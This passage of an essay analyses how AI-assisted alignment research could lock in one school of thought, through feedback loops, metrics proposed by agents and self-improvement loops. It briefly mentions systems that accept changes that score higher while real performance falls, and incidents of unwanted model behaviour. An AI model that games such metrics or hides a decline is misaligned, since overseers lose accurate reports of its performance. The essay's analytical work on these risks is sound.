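
### Models that learn from what they helped to write

The evidence for the third link is mostly mathematical. In 2024, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues proved that when a model is repeatedly retrained on those of its outputs that people prefer, it moves towards the highest-scoring outputs and loses its variety. Mixing in some original data each round keeps the process stable. In 2025, Falahati and colleagues extended this work to two groups that both filter a model's outputs but want different things. They proved that no repeated filtering of the Bradley–Terry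 kind can simultaneously preserve diversity, give both groups equal influence and make the result independent of the starting point.

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) worked out when a loop between people and an AI model leads them to a false belief. In their mathematical model, each person keeps making noisy measurements of an unknown quantity. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result. Each person treats this report as independent evidence, although it already includes their own earlier opinion. They therefore count that opinion twice, become too confident, and pass the extra confidence back to the AI.

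Whether this matters depends on trust. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives each person's stated belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives the AI's, where 1 means taking it at face value. The group never reaches the truth if

number of people × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Above this threshold, recycled opinion grows faster than new evidence. Both weights need to be only slightly above 0.1 with 100 people, but above about 0.32 with ten raters. Weights that high are plausible for researchers who use an AI model to help them read papers.

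Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people who consulted an AI authority about four disputed topics. On every topic, opinions clustered near one extreme. But this is weak evidence, because a single small language model played all the people and the authority, and nobody in the simulation could look at new evidence.

Their data from real users are mixed. In about 838,000 conversations on a ChatGPT site, the diversity of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages turned downwards after each of three model updates. Over the whole period, however, it fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, only two of six measures showed a statistically significant effect. They call the evidence preliminary and say the effect still needs testing in science, where both authors and reviewers may use language models.

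Readers who know that AI-written papers contain hidden errors might discount them heavily. That would weaken the loop by lowering λ₂, but it might not help a small school. Researchers who discount all AI-written evidence will also discount evidence against their own school, so the largest school will keep its lead.

### Metrics that agents propose

The fourth link is a prediction by Bowkis and colleagues that when agents invent their own metrics of success, those metrics will contain flaws that are harder to spot than the flaws in human metrics. A flaw would then spread to all later research that optimises against the metric. Unlike a mistake in a paper, which affects the work that relies on its result, a flaw in a metric affects which results anyone looks for.

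Even when people write the metrics, one research programme's metric can quickly become a field's standard. Researchers introduced "performance gap recovered" in 2023 for weak-to-strong generalisation, and three years later Anthropic's studies were using it to score both research agents and a method for training them. Its spread doesn't mean the metric is flawed.

Repeated selection can also hide a decline in performance. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses systems that generate several changes, test them and keep the highest-scoring one if it beats the current version. Suppose every proposed change makes the system 1 point worse, but noise makes one of them look better in 30% of rounds. The system's real performance then falls by an average of 0.3 points per round, even though every accepted change scored higher than the version it replaced.

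That calculation assumes fresh test questions each round. If the system reuses the same questions, a version that once got a lucky score may be hard to replace, because its rivals have to beat a score that luck raised. The paper calls this possible effect lock-in but does not isolate it. An alignment method that did unusually well on an early benchmark could keep its reputation in the same way.

Doing more checks with the same metric may not reveal that the metric is wrong. Before 2008, analysts priced mortgage securities using correlations estimated from years when house prices only rose. Testing their formulas on more data from those years would not have revealed the danger.

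### Schools that have changed their minds

Alignment schools do change course, which is evidence against lock-in. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain why their team at Google DeepMind gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's activity into features that people may be able to interpret. They predicted that classifiers built from these features would generalise better to unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. They also realised that improving the standard metrics had taught them little about whether the tools were useful.

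Here a school acted on its own failed prediction, which should be rare under lock-in. It was slow to do so, though, and one commenter complains that the approach was dominant for years even though its failure was foreseeable.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. The interpretability team moved from trying to explain networks fully towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely had proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text was proving tractable. But most of the stated reasons concern new needs. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so its output reveals less. Incidents of unwanted behaviour also created demand for investigators who could find out what a model was "thinking".

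Evidence about AI systems therefore drove much of the change, but not all of that evidence suggested that the old agenda was mistaken. A team can be right to work on urgent problems without having answered its original question.

Both teams also moved towards near-term, measurable results, which is roughly the empirical school's standard. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that interpretability work then survives if it beats simpler methods on a metric, whether or not it produces understanding. A commenter on the DeepMind post fears that the next generation will abandon the search for fundamental understanding "before they even know what they've given up on". Others reply that small practical improvements account for most progress in the world.

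The ambitious agenda is a minority view, but it is not locked out, because it still has supporters and attracts outside interest. According to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), the start-up Goodfire argues that individual neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. It reports that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model increased the model's error by only 2.9%. The Information reports in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire in 2026 about an acquisition or partnership.

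### Telling progress from lock-in

Convergence can also be progress. Kuhn thought commitment to a paradigm was useful, because scientists with detailed expectations are more likely to notice when something doesn't fit. A developer who sees one school's share growing needs to know whether it is growing because the evidence supports that school.

A school's growth is easier to trust if the school records its predictions in advance and changes its methods when they fail, as the DeepMind team did. Growth is more suspicious if the school explains away every failure or stops making predictions that could fail.

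Another test is to compare insiders' ratings with outsiders'. Suppose the dominant school's average score for new papers rises from 6.0 to 7.5 over three years, while outside raters' average falls from 6.0 to 5.8. The school's researchers may be getting better only by their own standards, or the outsiders may have failed to follow a real advance. The developer should therefore check both sets of ratings against replications or other results that both groups accept.

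The study of star scientists suggests an experiment. A developer could train a few agents on a small school's ratings and give them enough computing power to compete. If the agents' work does unusually well on tests that several schools accept, the small school was probably losing for reasons other than quality.

### Safeguards

No one appears to have tested any safeguard against one school becoming entrenched in alignment research. Fixed seats for each school work well in the toy model, but they require a fixed list of schools. A developer who had assigned seats from Kirchner and colleagues' 2022 text clusters would now have no seat for interpretability. The list therefore needs regular review, preferably by people whose seats don't depend on it.

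Term limits stop one person from dominating a pool. But if the replacements learned from literature that earlier ratings shaped, each change of raters repeats the feedback loop, and shorter terms speed it up. In the fields that revived after a star's death, the new ideas came from outsiders. Term limits are therefore likely to help only if some replacements also come from outside.

Outside raters could come from neighbouring fields such as computer security or human factors. In aviation, aircraft flew into the ground while their autopilots did what the specification required. Aviation's own engineers had missed the problem, and human-factors researchers explained how pilots lost track of what the automation was doing. Outsiders are worse at judging technical detail, so they may be more useful for questioning the choice of problem than for checking a proof. Some of them should rate without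 AI assistance, or their judgements may not be independent of the models.

A developer can easily preserve the early raters' judgments by saving the first reward model and using it to score later papers. If the old and new models increasingly disagree, either researchers have learned something or their standards have drifted. The archived model shouldn't supply the reward, because it will be unreliable on new kinds of paper. Even keeping the first raters wouldn't stop the tilt from accumulating if each agent starts from the previous one, so the developer should also save the original starting model and return to it from time to time.

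Re-rating old work is probably the most informative check. Each year, the developer could mix a few older papers, including some that earlier raters rejected, in with the new ones and hide their dates and previous scores. If a theorem that scored 6 in 2026 scores 4 in 2028, the difference comes from the raters, who should explain it. A newly discovered error would justify the lower score, but "nobody works on this any more" would not.
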